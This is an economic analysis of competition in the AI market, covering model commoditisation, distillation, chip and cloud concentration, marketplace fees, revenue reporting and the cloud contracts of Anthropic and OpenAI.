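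Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied usage data from the marketplace OpenRouter and customers of Microsoft Azure. The number of companies creating models nearly doubled during 2025, from 43 to 85, but most of the newcomers made open-weight models, and the number of companies with closed models hardly changed. This roughly matches Vipra and Korinek's prediction that entry would be easy behind the frontier and much harder at the frontier itself.

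The leading companies do compete. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025, and the leading model usually stayed in first place for only a few months. But OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, and most firms switch less readily. About half of firms used more than one model by mid-2025, up from a quarter two years earlier, but most of these firms used a single model for over 90% of their work.

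In making the natural-monopoly argument, Vipra and Korinek assumed that running a model costs very little. That assumption has also become less accurate, because reasoning models and agents use far more tokens than the chatbots of 2023. Anthropic probably spends around a fifth of its revenue on serving customers. The more a lab spends on each customer, the less it gains by spreading the cost of training over more customers.

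### Are models becoming commodities?

A commodity is a product that customers treat as interchangeable, so sellers compete mainly on price. If AI models became commodities, owning the best one would no longer give a lab much power.

*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper from Georgetown University, argues that competition is moving from models to applications. It assumes that the abilities of frontier models are levelling off and that open-weight models are catching up. A business may spend months connecting a model to its software, testing prompts and getting security approval, so the companies that win these customers early could keep them even after better or cheaper models appear. The paper compares this with Google Search, which kept its users even though they could switch with one click. Models could therefore become commodities without AI becoming more competitive.

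The paper also argues that a financial crash wouldn't help newcomers, because accelerators would be obsolete within one to three years, whereas the networks that newcomers could buy cheaply after the telecoms bust of 2001 were long-lived. This is less convincing, because rental prices suggest that older chips stay useful longer than that. Cheap second-hand capacity could help a newcomer host models or train one that is behind the frontier.

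Meyers and Bourreau (2025) argue in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* that barriers to entry have turned out lower than competition authorities feared. Thousands of models exist, developers keep overtaking each other, and a start-up can adapt an open-weight model instead of paying to build its own. They also expect up-front costs to fall relative to running costs, which would reduce the advantage of size. Their paper for CERRE, a European think tank, received support from Amazon and Microsoft, among others.

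The Georgetown paper's main assumption has not held. In October 2025 it called continued gains from more training compute increasingly implausible, but frontier models have kept improving quickly since then. The scenario that the paper set aside now looks like the better description, and it is the one that fits Sutton's theory. In that scenario, quality still separates the labs and large training capacity gives a lasting advantage.

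Prices suggest that frontier models aren't commodities yet. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet customers used them for less than 30% of tokens. The 2026 version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, reports the same price gap. If the models were interchangeable, customers would not pay ten times as much. They may be paying for qualities that benchmarks miss, such as reliability on long tasks, or they may find switching troublesome.

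Even hosts that offer the same open-weight model don't seem to be perfect substitutes. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one host cuts its price by 10%, its use rises by only a little more than 10% in the short run. In a commodity market, the cheaper host would win most of its rivals' customers. The estimate is preliminary, because hosts may change prices in response to demand, and customers may react more strongly over several months.

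Commoditisation has gone furthest in undemanding work. Programmers tend to use models near the frontier, but Demirer and colleagues found that much weaker ones dominate translation and role-play. A lab can lose its pricing power in those uses and still charge a high price to customers who need its best model.

### Can newcomers copy their way in?

A Google engineer argued in a memo leaked in May 2023 that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage. Small models could learn from the answers of large ones, a technique called distillation. Stanford researchers had used it to make Alpaca, a small model based on Meta's LLaMA and trained on ChatGPT's answers.

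Vipra and Korinek were sceptical of such imitations, citing a study by Gudibande and colleagues which found that the imitations did well on general questions but lacked the breadth and depth of the originals. That evidence is now more than three years old, and the technique has become more useful. Meyers and Bourreau report that by 2025 many smaller developers were using large models to produce training data or to teach their own models to reason step by step. They think this helps explain the success of some smaller models, including DeepSeek's.

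Copying lowers the entry cost for a company willing to follow. In the Cournot example, reducing F from 400 to 100 makes room for nine firms instead of four. But someone has to build the original model first, and copying makes that less profitable. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on a new model that earns $1 billion a month, after serving costs, until a cheap copy appears. The lab needs ten months to recover its money, so if the copy appears after six, the lab loses $4 billion.

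Faster copying could therefore reduce the number of companies at the frontier while increasing the number behind it. It also gives the leading labs a reason to restrict access to their best models, and followers that depend on those models would then fall further behind. Meyers and Bourreau list this dependence as a risk to competition.

Cheaper training has a similar effect. Korinek and Vipra estimate that the compute used for frontier models grew 4.1-fold a year while spending on it grew 3.1-fold, so a dollar bought about a third more compute each year. The labs used the savings to buy more compute and increased their spending as well, as Sutton's theory would predict. Better training methods also help every lab that learns about them, including the leaders, which can use them to build a better model for the same price.

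A newcomer can therefore match last year's best models for much less than the leaders spent, but it can't do the same with this year's unless it discovers something its rivals haven't. DeepSeek showed that a little-known company can make important discoveries. Copying and cheaper training weaken the cost barrier for the many uses in which last year's level is good enough, but they haven't yet removed it for the work that customers pay most for.

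### Hosting

The entry cost for a host depends on which models it runs and for whom. A company can host an open-weight model by renting some accelerators, and it can get much of the saving from large batches without being enormous. The number of inference providers in Demirer and colleagues' data rose from 27 to 90 during 2025, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same models.

Supplying a frontier lab is very different, because the lab wants gigawatts of capacity at around $40 billion each, and five companies own most of the world's AI compute. Meyers and Bourreau judge that the hyperscalers win an even larger share of AI developers' business than of ordinary cloud business. Of the 13 AI developers whose cloud providers they list, 11 used at least one hyperscaler.

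Meyers and Bourreau nevertheless expect smaller clouds to gain market share as inference grows, because inference doesn't need such large connected data centres as training does. They point to Oracle and CoreWeave, which have attracted large contracts. Anthropic's contracts partly support this view. Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for about 57% of the $475 billion in contracts that Kahn counted, and SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda account for the rest. But SpaceX's contracts are easy to cancel, and Anthropic is one of very few customers large enough to finance a new supplier with its orders.

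Large-scale hosting is concentrated, and ownership of the machines has become more so overall. New suppliers can still enter the market when a lab promises them enough business.

### Chips

The chip market is the most concentrated of the three. Korinek and Vipra cite a Wells Fargo estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs. That figure overstates Nvidia's share of the AI chip market because it leaves out chips that aren't GPUs, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

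Nvidia's profits are better evidence of its market power. In Duvall and Ford's model, n identical Cournot firms each earn a margin of 1/n of the price, so four firms would each earn 25% and two would each earn 50%. Nvidia's gross margin on data-centre GPUs is about 75%. Part of that margin pays for research on the next generation of chips, but a company facing several close rivals could hardly charge so much.

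Software also protects Nvidia. Developers write much of their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and have to adapt it before it runs on other chips. Meyers and Bourreau note that open alternatives exist but have not reached their full potential, partly because chipmakers implement them differently.

Nvidia's rivals have their best chance in chips for inference. Meyers and Bourreau cite a Barclays forecast that Nvidia would supply almost all the chips for frontier training but only about half of those for inference. Each successful alternative weakens Nvidia's position, but it does less to reduce concentration further up the supply chain, because most chip designers still depend on the same few manufacturers.

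The main alternatives to Nvidia's GPUs come from the hyperscalers. A lab that switches to TPUs or Trainium chips depends less on Nvidia and more on Google or Amazon.

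## How can a cloud company use hosting to gain power over AI labs and customers?

A cloud company that hosts a lab's models can affect how much compute the lab gets, what it pays to reach customers and how much it costs to leave. Hosts already charge marketplace fees, require minimum payments, attach conditions to their investments and promote their own models in their software. They could also withhold compute from a rival or use the rival's business data against it. Anthropic warns investors that both could happen, but does not say that either has.

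Anthropic is the best-documented case because the same companies deal with it in several roles. In its amended prospectus, Anthropic says Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). They also supply most of its compute.

### Marketplace fees

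A cloud marketplace keeps a fee from each sale of Claude and sends the rest to Anthropic. The table combines the revenue Rijo reports for Anthropic with the marketplace shares in Anthropic's filings. The share for the first half of 2026 comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Share through marketplaces | Sales through marketplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
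| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 47% | $2.16 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | About 40% | $6.8 billion |

Anthropic did not publish a share for the third quarter alone, so the 40% is calculated from the 44% it reported for the first nine months of 2026. The lower third-quarter share may mean that its reliance on marketplaces has peaked, though one quarter is weak evidence.

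*Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙) cites a Reuters calculation that Anthropic paid about $351 million in fees on the $2.16 billion of 2025 sales, or 16 cents per dollar. At the same rate, it would have paid about $2.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Claude's basic price is the same on Bedrock as from Anthropic, so Amazon's fee comes out of Anthropic's margin. Amazon's own Nova models have no such cost, because a fee on them would only move money within Amazon. Labs also find it harder to resist a higher fee as their marketplace sales grow. A lab that makes a tenth of its sales through marketplaces can threaten to leave if a host raises its fee, but the threat is much less believable when the share is nearly half.

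A host also gains some power by collecting customers' payments. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and cloud companies were responsible for collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic warns that a dispute or delay could hurt its cash flow, even though its contracts are with the customers.

Anthropic also presents the arrangement as an advantage. According to *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界, the company argued in its draft prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have huge sales networks and can reach businesses that already use their clouds, at a scale no single company could easily match.

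The fee can be good value even if many marketplace customers would have bought Claude anyway. Suppose a customer spends $50 and Anthropic spends $8 on compute to serve them, roughly its recent average. A direct sale leaves Anthropic with $42, while a marketplace sale leaves it with $34 after an $8 fee. Selling through the marketplace is worthwhile if at least about a fifth of its customers would not otherwise have bought Claude. That seems plausible for businesses with strict purchasing rules, but this calculation leaves out the bargaining power Anthropic loses as it comes to depend on the marketplace.

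### Who counts the sale?

Anthropic and OpenAI record sales through cloud companies differently, which makes their revenues hard to compare. When a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue (gross reporting) and the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the seller and counts only its own share, about 20 cents (net reporting), according to Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

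US accounting rules allow both gross and net revenue reporting. A company reports the gross amount if it is the principal, meaning it provides the service itself rather than just arranging for another company to do so. Anthropic considers itself the principal because it sets the price and delivers the service. This is easy to accept for Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, but more debatable for Bedrock, where AWS runs the machines and the serving software.

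OpenAI told its investors and staff that Anthropic's gross reporting, which doesn't subtract marketplace fees, inflated its revenue by billions of dollars. That claim is too high for 2025, when subtracting the fees would have lowered revenue by 8%, from $4.59 billion to $4.23 billion. But Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion by late May 2026. If 48% of that went through marketplaces at the 2025 fee rate, the fees came to about $3.7 billion a year, so OpenAI's claim was reasonable by the time newspapers reported it in June.

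Counting only 20 cents of each dollar would shrink Anthropic's revenue much more, but the comparison would be unfair because Anthropic keeps about 84 cents and has to pay for compute out of it. OpenAI's 20 cents is probably what it receives after Microsoft has covered the cost of running the model.

Whether a lab subtracts marketplace fees from its revenue affects the ratios that investors use to compare labs, but not its profit. Anthropic reported revenue of $1.77 for each dollar it spent on compute in the first nine months of 2026, and would have reported about $1.64 if it had subtracted the fees.

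### Contracts that make leaving expensive

Anthropic has promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The commitments are take-or-pay, so Anthropic must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity, but only as the suppliers make it available.

Minimum payments protect a host from cheaper competitors. Suppose a lab has promised a host $10 billion this year but needs only $7 billion of compute. A competing host offers to do $1 billion of that work for $800 million. Switching would save the lab $200 million if there were no minimum, but because the lab still owes the full $10 billion, switching adds $800 million to its costs. The competitor would have to do the work for free to match the first host.

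This matters little to Anthropic while it needs more compute than it can get. But if demand fell, Anthropic would have to cut its spending with smaller suppliers first, even if they were cheaper.

Hosts have good reason to ask for these promises, because they make it easier to borrow for a new data centre. Anthropic seeks similar promises from its own business customers.

Cloud companies also give discounts to ordinary customers who commit to spending a minimum amount. If a bank has promised AWS $10 million a year but is on course to spend only $8 million, it can buy $2 million of Claude through Bedrock at no extra cost, provided those purchases count towards the minimum. Buying the same tokens directly from Anthropic would cost it another $2 million. Customers therefore have a reason to buy through the marketplace, where the lab pays a fee.

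Charges for moving data out of a cloud also give customers with large archives a reason to use whichever models their present cloud offers, and competition authorities have looked at these charges closely. At an illustrative rate of 5 cents per gigabyte, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of stored records would cost $50,000, and a customer might pay again each time it needed a fresh copy elsewhere. The charges are small for the text that goes in and out of a model, because a million tokens take up about 4 megabytes and would cost about a fiftieth of a cent to move.

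Exclusivity goes further, because it stops a lab from using or selling through other clouds. Customers who want the model then have to use one host, and the lab cannot switch if that host raises its prices. The clearest example is Microsoft's early partnership with OpenAI, which the two companies have since loosened. An exclusive host can argue that it would not have paid for so much specialised capacity if a competitor could have benefited from it.

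### Investment with conditions

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches compute-capacity milestones in their contracts. Google's offer of up to $20 billion depends on Anthropic's revenue and on conditions in its compute agreements with other companies, according to Zinner. The offer falls by as much as $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside Anthropic's stock-market listing.

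The conditions on a cloud company's investment can influence a lab without giving the investor any say in the lab's decisions. If Anthropic considers moving a large project from Amazon's Trainium chips to another supplier, it has to consider both which chips are cheaper and whether the move would delay Amazon's next $5 billion. Outsiders can't tell how demanding the conditions are because, as Rijo found, Google's revenue targets, the units of capacity that release Amazon's money and the price of the chips are blacked out in the contracts Anthropic filed.

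The money still on offer is worth at most $35 billion, while Anthropic held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The offer is therefore unlikely to change where Anthropic buys its compute unless prices are close. Such an offer would have mattered far more in 2023, when Amazon began investing and Anthropic's annual revenue was $41 million, and it would still matter far more to smaller labs.

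Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic that have not converted into shares. When the loans fall due, Amazon has the unusual right to recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. Anthropic would then receive less cash from a company it depends on for sales.

Cloud companies' shares give them less control than the size of their stakes suggests. Anthropic expected Amazon to own 14.7% of its stock after its listing, and Google 13.7%. But cloud companies hold mostly Class N shares, which generally have no votes. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust can choose a majority of the board.

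The investment agreements also cap Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. These caps offer Anthropic little protection because each investor can waive its own cap. Amazon's expected stake was already above its cap, although the agreement may measure ownership differently.

Non-voting shares can also make a cloud company's ties to a lab harder for investors to see. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and notes that the prospectus defines major shareholders and related parties by their voting shares, so the sections that list them leave out Amazon and Google. Investors have to piece together the two companies' relationships with Anthropic from other parts of the prospectus and from the partners' reports.

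### Compute, information and placement

A host could do more damage to a lab by withholding compute than by raising its fee. Contracts normally set how much capacity a lab will get, but a lab that grows faster than expected needs more, and the host can decide who gets its spare machines. It can give its own researchers priority without refusing the lab outright.

Late delivery alone is expensive for a lab during a compute shortage. If short-term compute costs 50% more than compute under a long contract, a lab that replaces $1 billion of late capacity pays an extra $500 million. If the lab can't find a replacement, it has to turn customers away or postpone research.

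Anthropic warns that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reports. Anthropic can leave its main cloud contracts only over a serious breach, and ordinary delays probably wouldn't count as one.

The hyperscalers could also risk displeasing Anthropic, at least as a buyer of compute, because its payments are a small share of their revenue. Cape Fear Advisors averaged each of Anthropic's commitments over its term and compared the yearly amount with the supplier's revenue. The payments come to about 1.5% of revenue for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft and 4.1% for Google's parent, Alphabet, but 39% for the smaller cloud company Akamai and 63% for SpaceX. Akamai and SpaceX therefore have a much stronger reason to deliver on time.

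Hosts can also learn a lot about a lab's business. A lab has to order compute years ahead, which reveals how fast it expects to grow, and its daily usage shows whether it was right. If the lab sells through the host's marketplace, the host also sees its prices and contract terms. If the host knows that a retailer pays $45 for work with a list price of $50, it can offer its own model at $44, while another competitor would have to guess what the retailer pays.

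According to Forlini, Anthropic warns that what suppliers learn "could inform their competitive strategies". Anthropic added in the draft prospectus that knowledge of its prices and terms might affect how much compute the cloud companies give it and how hard they promote its products. The cloud companies do have access to this information, but no public evidence shows that they have misused it. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, since a lab that lost a customer to a slightly lower bid might never find out why.

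Favourable placement is easier to observe. A host can list its own model first, make it the default or build it into software that customers already use. In 2025, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, described how Microsoft was pushing Copilot to its business customers and Google was building Gemini into Search. A rival lab with a better model may still lose these users because they never look for an alternative.

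There is less sign of favouritism within the marketplaces. AWS recommends Claude Platform on AWS as the default for start-ups that use its cloud, even though Amazon has its own models. The three hyperscalers also buy Anthropic's models for their own use or products. New Claude features reach Bedrock late, but possibly only because Amazon needs time to adapt them to its systems.

### Would a host gain by pushing out a rival?

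A host could use its control over compute or its marketplace to weaken or exclude a competing lab, which is known as foreclosure. A simple example suggests that a host may have little to gain from this. The example's 16% fee matches the one Anthropic paid in 2025, and the other figures are invented.

| For each unit sold | Rival's model | Host's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Price to the customer | $50 | $50 |
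| Fee paid to the host | $8 | None |
| Rival's payment for compute | $40 | None |
| Host's cost of that compute | $30 | $30 |
| Rival's profit | $2 | None |
| Host's profit | $18 | $20 |

The host already earns $18 from the rival's sale, $8 from the fee and $10 from the compute. If it replaces the rival with an equally good model of its own, it earns $20, gaining only the $2 profit that the rival was making.

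Even that gain is easy to lose. The host gains nothing if 10% of the rival's customers follow the rival to another cloud, since 90% of $20 is the $18 it had before, and it is worse off if more leave. It also loses the whole gain if its model is slightly worse and customers will pay only $48 for it. And it has to develop the model first. At $2 a sale, it needs 500 million sales to recover each extra $1 billion of research.

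A host may prefer to offer rival models because it earns money whichever model the customer picks, and a wide choice attracts customers who then buy storage and other services.

However, this reasoning depends on the rival having a thin profit margin, and Anthropic's is much wider. Its accounts for the first half of 2026 imply that it spent about $8 of every $50 of revenue on compute for customers and $20 on compute for research. Suppose a single host supplies all of that compute, at a cost to itself of three-quarters of what it charges, and also takes an $8 fee. The host makes a profit of $15, and Anthropic has $14 left for staff, other costs and profit.

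The next table shows what the host would earn by taking over these sales with an equally good model. The result depends on whether the host would have to pay for extra research or already has a frontier lab that would do it anyway. The table leaves out staff and other costs.

| Situation | Profit from hosting the rival | Profit from replacing it and keeping every customer | Share of customers the host must keep |
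|---|---|---|---|
| Rival with a thin margin | $18 | $20 | 90% |
| Rival like Anthropic, host pays for extra research | $15 | $29 | 68% |
| Rival like Anthropic, host already does the research | $15 | $44 | 34% |

A host is therefore much more tempted to exclude a rival when the rival is profitable and the host has its own frontier lab. Google fits this description best. Amazon and Microsoft have weaker in-house models, so they would probably lose many customers by excluding Claude. The example also exaggerates any one host's power. Anthropic buys compute from several hosts and sells Claude through them, so none could exclude it alone.

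### When does foreclosure pay?

A host has more reason to turn a rival away when capacity is scarce. If it has idle machines, it loses $18 a unit by excluding the rival, unless it wins over the rival's customers. If every machine is busy, it can use the rival's capacity to serve anyone who will pay more than $48 for the host's own model. It could instead raise the rival's compute price from $40 to $42 and collect the same $20, but a long contract may fix the price. A lab is therefore most at risk of being refused capacity it has not yet secured, which is what a fast-growing lab needs most.

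A rival can also threaten the host's other products. An AI agent that writes reports and answers questions might take business away from Microsoft's Office or Google Search. Suppose that each sale of the rival's thin-margin model costs the host $5 in lost profit elsewhere. Each sale is then worth only $13 to the host. If the host excluded the rival, some customers would use it through another cloud and would still cost the host $5 each. Exclusion would therefore be profitable if the host kept more than 72% of the customers, rather than more than 90%.

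The host may also accept lower profits now to dominate the market later. In the thin-margin example, it could sell its own model at $45 and still earn $15. A rival that matched this price would pay a $7.20 fee and $40 for compute, and so lose $2.20 on every sale. Economists call this a margin squeeze. If all the customers switched to the host's model, the host would earn $3 less per sale than before, or $6 less over two years for each unit of yearly sales. If the rival then closed and the host raised its price to $55, the host would earn $7 more per sale than before the squeeze and recover the $6 in less than a year.

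That plan works only if the rival closes and no other lab takes its place. Anthropic has large savings and sells through several clouds, and other labs compete with it at the frontier. A small lab that depends on one host is a more realistic target.

A cloud company has less reason to shut out a rival AI lab if it owns part of that lab. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Amazon valued its Anthropic holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, more than twice the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon over ten years. If Amazon's actions cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, Amazon would lose about $24 billion on paper. As a shareholder, Amazon also benefits when Anthropic sells Claude through Google. The drawback for customers is that Amazon has less reason to compete hard with Anthropic, because any sales that Amazon's Nova models win from Claude reduce the value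 of its investment.

Most hosts are safer taking a larger share of a successful lab's income than excluding the lab. The AI Now Institute argues that cloud companies profit whichever models succeed, because someone has to pay for the machines that produce every answer. They control the supply when compute is scarce, and their own costs fall if models become more efficient. The thin-margin example fits this argument, since the host receives 90% of the combined profit without developing a model.

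In that example, raising the fee from $8 to $10 would earn the host the same $20 as replacing the rival, without having to pay for research. Customers would notice nothing at first, but the lab would have less money to improve its models. How much a host can raise its fee depends mainly on what the lab could earn by selling elsewhere.

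## How far can AI labs and customers escape dependence on one cloud?

AI labs can stop relying on a single cloud company, and OpenAI and Anthropic largely have. They now depend on several large companies, some of which compete with them or guarantee their suppliers' debts. Customers can switch more easily than labs, especially if they use open-weight models, but moving a small application can cost more than it saves.

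### How OpenAI loosened its ties to Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive partner, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI ran its models on Azure, and businesses that wanted them from a cloud company had to buy from Microsoft.

By 2025 Microsoft had only a right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing, so OpenAI could go to another cloud if Microsoft turned a contract down. In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years.

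Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's compute purchases in late 2025, in a deal that let OpenAI become a for-profit business, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). OpenAI could now buy compute from anyone, though it said it would spend $250 billion on Azure. It still couldn't sell its models freely, because Microsoft kept exclusive access to them until the two companies agreed that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that rivals or exceeds human intelligence.

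In February 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon (OpenAI, 2026). Amazon would invest $50 billion, $15 billion at first and the rest once certain conditions were met. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with AWS and promised to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. AWS also became the only outside cloud company allowed to sell Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. Customers who buy Frontier from Amazon use it on Bedrock, while those who buy it from OpenAI use it on Azure, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*. Amazon has since invested the full $50 billion and owns roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

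Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models ended on 27 April 2026. The table shows the current terms from the two companies' joint statement (Microsoft, 2026). The 20% rate comes from Ars Technica.

| | Before | Since 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale through other clouds | Microsoft had exclusive rights | OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud |
| New products | Not covered in the statement | First on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them |
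| Microsoft's licence to the models | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% revenue share, linked to AGI | 20% through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of its sales of OpenAI products | None |

*OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for no longer sharing its revenue from OpenAI products. OpenAI thereby lost the roughly 20 cents it had been recording from each dollar that customers spent on its models through Microsoft. The companies' payments also no longer depend on whether OpenAI has achieved AGI (Quartz, 2026), so Microsoft can't lose its income early because of a technical breakthrough.

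Microsoft may earn money when customers use OpenAI's models on a competing cloud. Suppose Microsoft's 20% share applies to all of OpenAI's revenue and Amazon charges the 16% fee that Anthropic paid in 2025. A $100 sale on Bedrock would bring Microsoft $20 and Amazon $16, leaving OpenAI with $64 to cover compute and everything else. A direct sale would leave it with $80. The April statement doesn't give the size of the cap on Microsoft's payments, so outsiders can't tell how soon they might stop.

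OpenAI once relied exclusively on Microsoft's Azure, and its contracts give a rough idea of how far it has moved away. It has promised $250 billion to Microsoft, about $300 billion to Oracle and $138 billion to Amazon, so Azure's share of those three commitments is about 36%.

### How Anthropic divides its work

Anthropic runs its models on Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips. It has built software that assigns work to these chips across its cloud suppliers, and says this took "years of significant investment", as Forlini reports. A model's parameters can be copied from one type of chip to another, but engineers need to write and tune the programs that do the arithmetic separately for each type, and check that the model's answers are still good.

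The software lets Anthropic use whichever chip is cheapest for a job and makes a threat to move work more believable, but it doesn't create spare capacity. A lab that loses a supplier with a quarter of its capacity can move all the work to the others only if it was using at most 75% of the total. Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to Global Data Center Hub. In an emergency it could keep serving customers by pausing research, which uses most of its compute, but its models would soon fall behind.

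The next table shows Anthropic's largest disclosed suppliers. The yearly averages for the three hyperscalers come from Sean, and the others follow from the contract terms.

| Supplier | Commitment | Ends | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | $6.7 billion |
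| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | About $37 billion at full capacity |
| Anthropic Direct leases | $125.2 billion before interest | After five years | About $25 billion |

Ranking the contracts by annual payments instead of total value changes their order. Google's total is about the same as SpaceX's, but at full capacity SpaceX would receive more per year than Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. The SpaceX contract would then cost almost as much per year as all of Anthropic's compute did in the third quarter of 2026, when spending ran at $39 billion a year.

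SpaceX gives Anthropic access to Nvidia GPUs without going through a hyperscaler, but it also owns xAI, a competing lab. It began renting out capacity as its own model development faltered, according to The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*, and Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month. If xAI's models improve, SpaceX may want to use those GPUs itself.

Anthropic and SpaceX can each cancel their compute agreement on 90 days' notice after the initial periods. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic normally arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it is available, so a cancellation could leave a gap of 9 to 15 months. Anthropic would have to fill it with expensive short-term capacity, if it could find enough. SpaceX would lose payments worth 63% of its revenue. The harm to both companies makes a sudden exit unlikely but still possible.

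### Anthropic's own data centres

Anthropic Direct is Anthropic's plan to lease chips itself and put them in dedicated data centres. Its partners find the land, power and buildings, and run the sites. Anthropic commits to a building early and chooses most of the chips later, which lets it wait for newer ones. The first site opened in 2026. Fluidstack provides development and operating services.

Buying chips and housing them in a powered shell, a building with electricity but no chips, could cost over a third less than renting from a neocloud. 22V Research (2026) puts recent deals with the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda at about $16 million per megawatt a year for Nvidia's Vera Rubin. A powered shell costs about $2 million per megawatt a year. At Bernstein's prices, a megawatt of Vera Rubin racks costs $26.8 million, or $6.9 million a year over five years at 9% interest. Adding the shell and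 $1.3 million for electricity brings the total to about $10 million a year.

This comparison is rough because it leaves out staff and repairs, and the two firms may measure megawatts differently. Anthropic also leases many of its chips from Broadcom, which needs a profit of its own.

Under Anthropic Direct, a hyperscaler doesn't run the data centre day to day, but it may still be part of the deal. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Epoch AI reports another $15.2 billion of loans for data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity. Google provides conditional support for these loans if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Google therefore designs the chips and helps to make the buildings affordable even where it isn't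 the host.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, because investors will lend if established companies take on part of the risk. That is good for Anthropic's growth but less encouraging for its independence, since those companies are also its suppliers.

Some of the power contracts run for 20 years with annual price rises, and Anthropic has to cover fuel costs without a cap. Some planned sites will have their own gas-fired power plants. The Broadcom chip leases last only five years, so Anthropic could return the first chips and still owe 15 years of power payments at the same site.

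Forkast argues, fairly, that no single landlord or cloud provider controls the bottleneck in Anthropic's supply. Its claim that no single hardware vendor does either looks too optimistic. 22V Research expects custom chips from Broadcom to make up more than 70% of Anthropic's fleet by the end of the decade. If Broadcom then delivered late, even the best software for moving work between chips would be of limited use.

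Anthropic needs the clouds' money less than it used to. Its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The new shares alone would have brought in about $66.5 billion, so the total may include shares sold by existing owners. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company doesn't receive the proceeds from existing owners' shares.

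### How much the clouds depend on the labs

The hyperscalers have also come to rely on a few labs. The clearest evidence is their order backlogs, the work customers have contracted for but not yet received. AWS had a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September 2026, as Sean reports. Microsoft's commercial backlog was $677 billion, up 73% in a year, according to 杨's *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (2026). The table compares these totals with the labs' contracts.

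| | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | $578 billion | $677 billion |
| OpenAI's contracts | $138 billion (24%) | $250 billion (37%) |
| Anthropic's minimum | $110 billion (19%) | $44.9 billion (7%) |
| Both labs | 43% | 44% |

OpenAI's shares are approximate, because it has already used some of the capacity and may have signed other contracts. But Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of a $625 billion backlog, which supports a figure of this size.

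A cloud company's backlog overstates the labs' share of its business because it leaves out many other customers, who pay as they go. Anthropic's minimum commitment averages $11 billion a year, which is about 6% of AWS's annual revenue at the rate implied by Synergy's third-quarter figures and 1.5% of Amazon's total revenue, including retail.

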